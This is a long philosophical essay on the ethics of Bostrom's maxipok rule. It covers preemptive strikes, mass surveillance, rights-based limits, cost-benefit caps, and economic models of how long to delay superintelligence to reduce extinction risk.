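Fanatical gambles are troubling because they will almost certainly fail, but a sacrifice that is likely to work can also be troubling if it is imposed on people who never agreed to it. Someone who gives their own money to existential safety takes nothing from anyone else, but a government imposes a sacrifice on others if it bombs a foreign laboratory or films all its citizens, two measures Bostrom has discussed.

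### A preemptive strike

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can make a wide range of objects with atomic precision. Assemblers could make tiny robots that copy themselves and destroy the biosphere, and these are much easier to build than any defence against them. Designs may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers. Someone would eventually release the robots, so the only option is to stop the technology from spreading until defences are ready. Bostrom hopes that most states would accept regulation and monitoring, but some might refuse.

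He argues that other states would then have a responsibility to use force if necessary, because the need to prevent the destruction of humankind overrides the usual prohibition on violating national sovereignty. He would treat the decision to go ahead without enough regulation as an act of aggression, since it endangers the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would. But he attaches conditions:

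- Failing to act would lead to existential catastrophe with high probability.
- All efforts at persuasion have failed.
- The attackers use no more force than they need to reduce the threat to an acceptable level.

He adds that it may be right to compensate the people of the country, since many of them bear little or no responsibility for what their leaders did.

None of this follows from maxipok. Suppose a strike would kill a million people and lower existential risk by one in a hundred million. Literal maxipok favours the strike. So does the expected-value rule if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, because the cut in risk is then worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom's conditions forbid it, because the technology is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who wanted only to maximize the probability of an OK outcome wouldn't stop at an "acceptable" level of threat either, and would pay compensation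 only if this made the world safer. The conditions look more like the ones philosophers have traditionally set for just wars, such as last resort and proportionality.

We can also defend the strike in Bostrom's case without maxipok. It would probably save the eight billion people now alive, and many people who believe firmly in rights think that states may use force against someone who is about to get everyone killed. It is harder to know that we are in such a case. Bostrom wants the public to think about it in advance, because democracies find it difficult to act before they have seen what is at stake, and here the first demonstration might kill everyone. But a government would then have to start a war based on its own forecasts of a danger that no one had yet seen.

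### Universal surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilization that discovers it. His hypothesis is that technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless humanity becomes much better at governing itself. In one scenario, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials such as glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them beforehand.

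Bostrom describes a system that might make this possible, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. If AI software detects suspicious activity, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how people could use such a system. If it cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

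Without such a system, a frightened state might lock up anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. If the people it locked up were only just above that threshold, about 99 out of 100 would be innocent. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also considers a biological weapon that would allow one person to kill billions. A state that refused to monitor its citizens closely enough to prevent this, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would then be a "delinquent" member of the international community.

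Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should build the Panopticon. His paper gives no overall verdict, and he says the reason it offers for stronger surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and that a captured world government might never allow a better alternative. He suggests starting with limited measures such as closer oversight of biological laboratories. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often overlook how conditional Bostrom's claims are.

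Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in certain scenarios. But he also argues that we might have only hours or days to act after the appearance of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, so a surveillance system would help only if it already existed. We could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later use the system to impose totalitarian rule, and suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent parties to agree before it can operate. Even if the project made totalitarianism somewhat more likely overall, he thinks the risk might be worth accepting.

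Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a long-lasting fall of more than half in world output. Humanity could recover from many such disasters, so preventing them matters mainly to people alive at the time, and we don't need maxipok to explain why we should prevent them. Maxipok makes a difference when the benefit is much smaller. Suppose a century of universal surveillance would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million and would certainly end without lasting harm. Literal maxipok favours the surveillance, however miserable it makes people. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the cut in risk is worth ten billion lives, so the expected-value rule would also favour the surveillance, even if it took away everything good in the lives of everyone now living.

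### Neglect and atrocity

In *The hinge of history* (2021), the moral philosopher Peter Singer accepts that our choices might determine whether conscious beings populate billions of stars, but he worries about what people might do in response. Drawing on the philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, he argues that viewing present problems in terms of existential risk can shrink them to almost nothing, unless they threaten extinction, and can provide a rationale for doing almost anything that improves our odds of surviving long enough to spread beyond Earth. Singer adds that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis justified theirs by the goal of a "Thousand-Year Reich". He doesn't suggest that anyone now writing about humanity's future would condone atrocities, but he says Marx never imagined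 that a regime would terrorize its people in his name.

The philosopher Alice Crary is much harsher in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She argues that longtermists let the sheer number of future people outweigh present moral problems, and that their reasoning would justify "almost any means", including steps that led to the suffering and death of millions. She acknowledges that not all longtermists contemplate violence, but says even those who oppose it offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against reasoning like a murderous dictator's.

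These critics charge that the rule neglects people who need help now and that it could excuse atrocities. We should assess these charges separately, because either problem can occur without the other. A donor who gives everything to asteroid defence may neglect the poor without attacking anyone. A government could give generously to the poor and still bomb another country in the name of existential safety.

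Crary's main example of neglect is climate change. She objects that MacAskill and Ord rank it below AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to cause extinction, although it is already killing people and driving them from their homes. She also points out that, on Ord's own account, environmental damage could cause political instability and so make other existential dangers worse. A follower of maxipok should take this second objection seriously, because it concerns the size of existential risk. But her moral objection remains even if climate change adds nothing to existential risk, because literal maxipok would then give no weight to the people climate change kills.

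The charge of neglect is therefore correct if maxipok is taken literally. How much neglect would follow in practice depends on how much people already spend on existential safety. In a later column, *¿Sobreviviremos los próximos 100 años?*, Singer (2024) considers a thousandfold increase over an estimate of what governments were spending on the task in 2020, and writes that it would be hard to argue that this was too much. Because spending starts from such a low level, governments can do far more about existential risk without abandoning the poor, but maxipok sets no limit on how much more they should do.

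The charge that prioritizing existential risk could justify atrocities assumes both that future lives count and that it is permissible to harm people whenever this does enough good for others. Maxipok doesn't distinguish between harming and failing to help, since it ranks every act, whether a donation or a massacre, by its effect on the probability of an OK outcome. Taken literally, it recommends a massacre if that would raise the probability most.

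Singer's historical examples are weaker evidence for this charge. A follower of maxipok could say Stalin miscalculated, since his crimes didn't bring about the promised future. But people who believe that everything is at stake may be especially likely to miscalculate, and the size of the future removes an ordinary check on them. Hardly anyone would accept killing ten million people to save one million. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, killing ten million seems proportionate if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion, and no one can estimate the effects of a massacre that precisely.

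Singer advises focusing on ways of reducing extinction risk that also benefit people living now or soon. He claims that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to reduce the risk as almost anything else, and is worth doing anyway. He gives no evidence that it is as likely to reduce the risk, and it seems doubtful that schools reduce the risk from engineered pathogens as much as work on pathogens does. But some work aimed directly at extinction risk also meets his condition. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that measures against engineered pandemics, such as disease monitoring and stockpiles of antidotes, would also help contain ordinary epidemics.

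Crary thinks Singer's advice doesn't go far enough. In her view, we can't see why some groups are so vulnerable unless we understand the history of the injustices they have suffered, and anyone who compares amounts of well-being from a detached standpoint will miss this. If she is right, we may misjudge both whom a policy harms and what we owe them. But we would still need to decide what to do when an injustice would make humanity safer. Defenders of existential safety have proposed several limits for such cases.

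### Rights and side constraints

A side constraint limits what we may do in pursuit of any goal. For example, most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. They object because they think the patient has a right not to be used in this way, not because they value his life more than the other five lives.

MacAskill appeals to such a constraint in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), writing that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when this would bring about the best outcome. He adds the more practical reason that simple calculations in favour of harmful actions are almost never correct. Ord gives similarly practical advice in *The Precipice* (2020), warning that people feel entitled to do whatever it takes when the stakes are immense and others are slow to act, and that one person acting without integrity could discredit the whole cause.

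The practical reasons follow from maxipok, because miscalculations and scandals make existential catastrophe harder to prevent. But they give no reason to refuse a violation that would stay secret and really lower the risk. MacAskill's claim about harm would still give a reason, but it does not follow from maxipok. Even Bostrom's remark that there are other moral *ends* doesn't quite allow for it, because we can weigh ends against each other, whereas a constraint is supposed to limit what we do for the sake of any end.

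An absolute constraint would forbid a violation however much it lowered existential risk. But few people accept that killing one innocent person would be wrong even if it saved everyone else. An absolute constraint also faces the problem Huemer raised for other lexical rules, because almost everything we do has some tiny chance of killing someone. Many philosophers therefore think rights give way when enough is at stake.

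Suppose that we may kill an innocent person only if this saves at least a thousand others. This rule would give people strong protection in ordinary life, but almost none if we count expected future lives. A strike that killed a million people would have to save only a billion, and with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, it would do so by lowering existential risk by one in ten million.

We could restore the protection by counting only people now alive. The strike would then have to lower the risk that everyone dies by at least 12.5 percentage points. One argument for this is that people who will never exist if we fail to act have no claim on us to be created, so they have no claim that could outweigh a living person's right. Someone who accepts this could still hold that future lives would be good and give us a strong reason to spend our own money on existential safety, but not a reason to kill. This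 view would also explain why Bostrom's case for a strike seems reasonable when catastrophe is likely and monstrous when it is very improbable.

### A parliament of moral theories

People who aren't sure whether there are any side constraints can still give them some weight. The simplest method is to multiply what is at stake on each moral theory by their credence in that theory. But, as we saw with Dichotomy, a theory they think improbable can then determine the choice if enough is at stake on it.

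Bostrom proposed a different method in a 2009 blog post, based on work with Ord. We imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote on what we should do. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the vote, which is meant to prevent a bare majority from ignoring everyone else. Bostrom called the model a metaphor that seemed roughly right, not a finished theory.

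This could limit sacrifices. Suppose we have 60% credence in a theory on which only existential risk matters and 40% in one that forbids killing innocent people. A strike would kill a million people and lower existential risk by one percentage point. If each delegate votes for their favourite option, they expect a 60% chance of the strike and a 40% chance that nothing happens, so the expected cut in risk is 0.6 points. Someone then proposes an inspection programme that would kill no one and lower the risk by 0.8 points. Every delegate prefers this to voting on the strike, so the inspections win.

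But if inspections would lower the risk by only 0.5 points, the delegates who care about existential risk do better by holding out for the strike, which then wins by 60 votes to 40. The parliament therefore protects people only if there is a good enough peaceful alternative or if we have more credence in theories that forbid the killing. The protection doesn't weaken as the future gets larger, though, because a theory's number of delegates depends on our credence in it and not on the number of lives it counts.

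The parliament is also an addition to maxipok, which by itself gives no weight to other goals. Moral uncertainty can also count in favor of existential safety. In 2013 Bostrom argued that if we are confused about what is valuable, we should preserve humanity's ability to find out, which an existential catastrophe would destroy. Delegates from many theories might therefore support existential safety while disagreeing about what we may do to achieve it.

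### When coercion makes catastrophe more likely

A follower of maxipok can accept limits on coercion without appealing to any other moral theory, because coercion may itself increase existential risk. Bostrom argued in 2013 that preventing existential catastrophe requires people to act before they have seen the disaster, which few institutions do well. He warned that leaders could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression, expand oppressive security services, or restrict the civil liberties that keep societies "free and sane". He thought this could easily cause a net increase in existential risk. In a note, he suggested that as we worry more about existential risk, we might worry less about smaller dangers such as terrorist attacks, so that total fear stays about the same.

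Universal surveillance, for example, could itself lead to permanent tyranny. As with Strong World Government, maxipok implies that we should reject surveillance if this risk is larger than the risk of extinction that surveillance removes. But maxipok gives no weight to milder permanent harms. A tyranny that lasted two centuries and then collapsed would count against surveillance only if it made an existential catastrophe more likely.

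Mistakes are also more likely when many governments can act alone. In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom describes the "unilateralist's curse". If several people share a goal but judge the evidence differently, and any of them can act alone, whoever acts is likely to have misjudged the situation. Suppose that a strike would make the world more dangerous, but 20 governments each have an independent 5% chance of concluding that it would make the world safer. The chance that at least one of them attacks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if they all want to protect humanity.

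Followers of maxipok therefore have reason to support a general rule against unilateral coercion, and to keep to it even when their own calculations favour an exception. This partly answers Singer, since the rule would restrain the people he fears, those who are confident that an atrocity will save the future. The rule also counts against Bostrom's view in 2002 that one powerful nation might have to act alone. But it protects people only because our judgment is unreliable. If many independent observers examined a planned atrocity and all correctly concluded that it would lower existential risk, literal maxipok would again support it.

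### What present people would pay

A government can also limit its spending on existential safety to what that safety is worth to its own citizens. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), argue that the usual longtermist argument "overshoots". It implies that governments should do more to prevent catastrophes, but also that they should demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minuscule reductions in existential risk. Most people care only somewhat about whether future generations exist, so they wouldn't accept such a policy. Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments can't base their policy on this argument. They propose standard cost-benefit analysis instead, which they claim would justify spending much more than governments do now, even if future generations didn't matter.

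They begin with the risk to people in the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%.
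2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% in the next one.
3. If a catastrophe kills five billion of at most nine billion people, and everyone is equally likely to be among them, each person's risk is 5/9 of this, or about 1.03%.
4. About 6% of Americans now alive will die in other ways during the decade, which leaves an average risk of about 1%.

This is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident. The estimate for AI is the most speculative and has the largest effect. Lowering it from 10% to 1% reduces the risk of a catastrophe in the next decade from 1.85% to about 0.9%. Ord's figure is for *existential* catastrophes from AI, which could include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, yet the calculation counts all of these as killing at least five billion people. But the authors note that they did not account for engineered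 pandemics that kill billions without causing an existential catastrophe, so some of their figures may be too low.

Suppose the US government will pay $10 million to prevent one death (an illustrative figure), and that there are 340 million Americans. On the assumptions above, lowering the risk of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points would save about 177,000 American lives in expectation, so the government should be willing to pay up to about $1.8 trillion to do it. That would fund a great deal of work on vaccines, protective equipment and laboratory safety, which are among the measures Shulman and Thornley discuss.

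The limit is much tighter for tiny reductions. Lowering the risk by one in a hundred million would save fewer than two American lives in expectation and justify spending about $18 million. If the government also valued each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives at the same amount, it should be willing to pay a quadrillion dollars, several times the world's annual output.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would still reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. This is plausible if the most effective measures pass the cost-benefit test, but not if spending more than present people would accept could reduce the risk much further. They also say that longtermists may try to persuade people to pay for goods that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges that would help civilization recover, and that governments should provide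 these to the extent that people are willing to pay. The cap can therefore rise, but only if people come to care more about the future.

The cap comes from outside maxipok, and it still applies when spending more would lower existential risk. But it limits only how much we spend on safety, not the means we use. Suppose a strike on another country would kill a million people and lower the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The American analysis counts only American lives, so it would leave out the million deaths. Even if we count everyone, the strike saves about 4.4 million lives in expectation and passes the test. We would still need to appeal to rights to explain what is wrong with it. If Bostrom is right that frightened voters would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter, we can't rely on public opinion to limit the means either.

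Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to this policy in politics and not push governments beyond the cap even when they could. Maxipok gives longtermists a reason to make this commitment, because voters who trust them are more likely to support measures that pass the test. But under Maxipok they would also have a reason to break it as soon as doing so would lower existential risk, and voters who understood this would have little reason to trust them. The commitment is credible only if longtermists also care about keeping their word, or about the people who would bear the cost.

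## Delaying advanced AI as a test of the rule

Delaying advanced AI could give researchers time to make it safe, but people would meanwhile go on dying of diseases that it might have helped cure. Maxipok gives no weight to those deaths unless they affect the probability of an OK outcome. Following the rule could therefore seriously harm people now alive.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

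In 2003 Bostrom asked how utilitarians should weigh safety against faster technological progress. He began with the case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived a hundred years, each year of delay in settling it would mean 10²¹ fewer lives.

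But Bostrom argued that safety matters far more. Suppose a constant number of people could live in the settled supercluster for a billion years. A one-year delay would then lose a billionth of the total. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would gain 1% of the total, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he concluded that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The number of stars doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both the gain and the loss.

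This calculation assumes that the delay itself adds no risk. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilization, and advanced technology would remove them. Ten years of delay would then add about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the gain. The figure of ten million years therefore applies to a net reduction of one percentage point, after counting all the delay's effects on existential risk.

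Bostrom gave a different answer to utilitarians with a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see humanity settle space, each person would lose about 40 years of life on average in an extinction. That makes extinction a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it is very important but doesn't override everything else. But Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1% that breakthroughs will let some people alive today live long enough to benefit from settling space. These utilitarians have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to want fast progress. Utilitarians who count all future lives should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

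### The price of a year's delay

Under literal maxipok, any reduction in existential risk is enough to justify delaying advanced AI. If the lives lost to delay also count, the reduction has to be large enough to outweigh them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, each year of delay would lose roughly 60 million lives. The break-even reduction in risk is this number divided by the number of lives at stake. For a year's delay, that is about 0.7 percentage points if only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, and only 6 × 10⁻⁹, less than a millionth as much, if 10¹⁶ future lives count.

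The figure of 0.7 points depends heavily on the assumption that AI would prevent the deaths. If it would prevent only a tenth of them, the break-even reduction falls to 0.07 points. If other research would find the same cures twenty years later, even a very long delay would lead to at most twenty years of additional deaths. AI also saves no one if it causes a catastrophe, so a 20% chance of catastrophe lowers the expected number of lives lost to a year's delay from 60 million to 48 million.

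New treatments would also need clinical trials and time to spread, as Bostrom points out when he discusses systems just short of AGI. This doesn't necessarily make delay less harmful. If a treatment would take 15 years to reach everyone, starting a year later still means it reaches everyone a year later.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

Some writers compare building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation they will die soon anyway. He argues that everyone now alive will similarly die within decades if nothing changes, and that superintelligence might prevent this.

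His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and live for another 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the threshold falls to 33%. If it also makes life twice as good, the threshold is 67%.

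These thresholds are high partly because the alternative is never to launch at all. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom adds the option of delay. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and *p*₀ the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. Safety research lowers that chance by a constant fraction each year, which we can write as continuous decay at a rate *r*. If the launch comes after *t* years, people can expect to live for another

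(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

years. The first term covers the time before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is greatest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), or immediately if the risk is already lower.

Suppose launching advanced AI today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and this risk falls by a twentieth each year. The best delay is then almost nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Life expectancy is 774 years with this delay, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. If the risk starts at 20%, it's best to launch at once. Waiting is most useful when safety improves at a moderate pace. A long delay is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and if it is very slow, too many people die during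 the wait for a small gain in safety.

In Bostrom's example, discounting future years at 3% a year raises the best delay from about 9 years to 15, because the distant years people might gain count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6 years. People who value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries should wait somewhat longer.

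Safety research may also progress unevenly. Bostrom expects it to be especially productive just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous the system is, it is better to use the results to decide when to deploy it than to fix a date in advance.

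The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off tends to shorten the best delay. It could lengthen the delay if years of life beyond about seventy had little value, but Bostrom rejects that view.

### The same choice under maxipok

Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later, but we can adapt his model to see roughly what maxipok implies. Suppose that dangers other than AI have a chance *b* each year of causing an existential catastrophe until a successful launch removes them. The probability of an OK outcome is then

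e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)),

which is greatest when the risk from AI has fallen to *b*/(*b* + *r*). At that point, the safety gained by waiting a little longer just equals the danger of waiting. Bostrom mentions that Binder published a model of this kind in 2021. The table assumes that the initial risk from AI is 50% and that *b* is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay for existing people | Risk at launch | Best delay under maxipok | Risk at launch |
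|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% | 64 years | 1.9% |
| 20% | 7 years | 10% | 21 years | 0.4% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 8 years | 0.1% |

In the second row, following maxipok raises the probability of an OK outcome from 68% to 92%. But it lowers the life expectancy of people now alive from 774 years to about 310, and four out of five of them die before the launch. In the first row, launching today is best for existing people, even with a 50% chance of extinction, while maxipok requires waiting until all of them are dead.

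If there were no other dangers, each year of waiting would make an OK outcome more likely, so under literal maxipok it would always be better to wait one more year. But waiting forever couldn't be best, because a civilization that never built advanced AI might never reach technological maturity, which would also be an existential catastrophe. The expected-value rule avoids this problem by giving a finite best delay. If the future would last for a billion years and the risk falls by 5% a year, that delay is about 330 years, after which the reduction in risk from another year of safety research is worth less than the year lost. This is far less than ten million years because the risk would by then be too small for any further delay to reduce it by a whole percentage point.

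Bostrom's paper therefore addresses a different question and doesn't revise maxipok. He had already distinguished the two kinds of utilitarian in 2003, and a note in the new paper repeats that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective. When readers challenged him online, he said he wasn't claiming that the person-affecting view was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought the view might deserve a voice in a moral parliament. He had planned to include the impersonal analysis but left it out because the paper was already long, and he said he might never write it.

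### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects to this division of labour in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He calls Bostrom's remark about future work "a kind of deniability clause", since it lets Bostrom disown a reckless policy as the mere result of a calculation. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially as misaligned AI may destroy everything before the future work appears. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot. People who remember only the slogan may not realize that it leaves out everyone who isn't yet alive.

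Häggström also objects that Bostrom considers what would be good for people but largely ignores what they want. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks no one should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring consent would limit maxipok as well, because its followers would have reason to stop a majority that wanted to launch sooner than was safest.

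Some online commenters argued that existing people care about what happens after their deaths. One added a modest concern of this kind to the model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50% initial risk and 5% yearly progress, this extends the delay from 9 years to about 22 and halves the risk at launch to 16%. Bostrom replied that governments' actual decisions are closer to benefiting present citizens than to benefiting all possible future people. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection, because even people who care mostly about themselves might give up that 10%.

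Another reader pointed to a note in which Bostrom says the risk could be read as the expected *fraction* of people who die in the launch. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live very long lives. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. But the gamble with everyone's lives is worse for the future, as in Parfit's comparison of the two wars, and a model that counts only present lives can't distinguish the two options. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even with the same results.

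Readers also complained that the models leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Others thought Bostrom should have estimated how likely we are to extend life without superintelligence. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make longer delays better for existing people. His paper includes scenarios in which death rates fall sharply before the launch, but doesn't say how probable they are.

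### The value of AI successors

We have so far assumed that an AI catastrophe would destroy the value of the future. Matthew Barnett argues that the usual utilitarian case for delay depends on this assumption, which its proponents rarely defend. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilization behind, but AI systems that replaced us might build one that spreads through space and contains vast numbers of flourishing minds. A utilitarian who cares equally about all sentient beings would then have no obvious reason to prefer human descendants. Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing, for example, that the AI systems wouldn't be conscious or would cause immense suffering. But he suspects that most advocates of delay rely on a preference for the human species.

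Maxipok is compatible with Barnett's point, because an OK outcome doesn't require our species to survive. Someone who follows the rule therefore has to judge how likely a civilization of AI successors is to be a flawed realization.

Some people reply to Barnett that AI systems would probably care about different things from us, whereas future humans will share much of our biology and culture. Barnett answers that developers will shape AI systems with human data, and that without better evidence, an AI civilization could just as easily be more valuable than ours as less valuable. Another reply is that the claim of equal value also needs evidence and shouldn't be treated as the default.

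The impersonal case for delay can succeed even if we expect a human civilization to be only slightly better than an AI one. Suppose that a year's delay results in 60 million deaths and lowers the chance of a fatal AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8.2 million present lives in expectation. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the delay is still worthwhile as long as we expect the AI civilization to be worse than the human one by more than about five parts in a million. If we expect it to be slightly better, the same calculation counts against delay. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which civilization we expect to be better, and we have very little evidence about that.

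If the two have equal expected value, only the effects on people now alive matter to the decision. Barnett considers a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of AI killing everyone from 2% to 1%. If AI would have saved all of the roughly 68 million people who die each year, the pause leads to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the world's population, while the lower risk saves 1% in expectation. The pause would then do people now alive more harm than good. It would benefit them overall if AI would have prevented less than about an eighth of those deaths.

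### Jones on growth and safety spending

The economist Charles Jones considers how much extinction risk society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. He made up the risk to illustrate the trade-off. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

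- *If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare,* society should use the AI for 40 years. It runs a one-in-three risk of extinction, and survivors become 55 times richer.
- *If welfare has a ceiling* (with a standard measure of risk aversion set at 2), society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, it shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

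In the second model, society runs the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. With the same ceiling on welfare, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% justifies a risk of at most 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. But if the faster growth comes with a halving of the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Longer lives justify more risk because the extra years are directly comparable with the years that extinction would take away, whereas extra consumption is worth little to people who are already rich.

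In Jones's model, more concern for future people makes society more cautious if AI only makes people richer. If AI also lengthens lives, more concern for future people can make society less cautious, because they would live longer too. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The total welfare of all future people then doubles, so a utilitarian would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50%. Someone following maxipok literally would reject the gamble at any risk of extinction, provided the world of shorter lives was an OK outcome.

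But this compares AI now with no AI ever. If waiting ten years makes AI safer, future people can still have the longer lives, and the main losers are those who die in the meantime. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower, but doesn't model this. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden 2024) extends Jones's analysis to include a pause. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing is best under some sets of assumptions.

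Society can also reduce the risk by spending more on safety, as Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, proposes. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. To allow for the limits of what money can do, Jones makes three main assumptions:

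1. AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, at the end of a ten-year period.
2. Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
3. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output on safety in each of the ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%. When Jones varies the assumptions across many simulations, the best spending level still averages above 8%. He gives no weight to future generations in these calculations. He admits that spending nothing can be best if the risk is low and the money achieves little. His assumption about how much spending reduces the risk is largely a guess, but the results suggest that people who care only about the living should want far more safety work, even if they oppose a long delay.

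### Short pauses and long bans

Some of the delays that people debated publicly in 2026 were very short. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of an extra year or two. If AI would otherwise prevent every death, about 120 million people would die because of a two-year delay. If only present lives count, the delay would therefore have to lower existential risk by about 1.5 percentage points to be justified. Under maxipok, any reduction in existential risk would justify that delay, or even one of centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an indefinite global ban, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. A follower of maxipok could support the ban if it did end, but not if it permanently deprived humanity of most of its potential.

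Followers of maxipok can still oppose a pause if they think it would make catastrophe more likely. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. For example, developers might move to less cooperative countries or secret military programmes, computing hardware might keep improving during the pause and allow a sudden and dangerous leap when it ends, or the system for enforcing the pause might lead to totalitarian rule. Suppose that a two-year pause has a 60% chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.2 points, which is enough to justify the pause under maxipok but far below the 1.5 points needed if only present people count. If the chances were reversed, followers of maxipok would oppose the pause even if no one died because of the delay.
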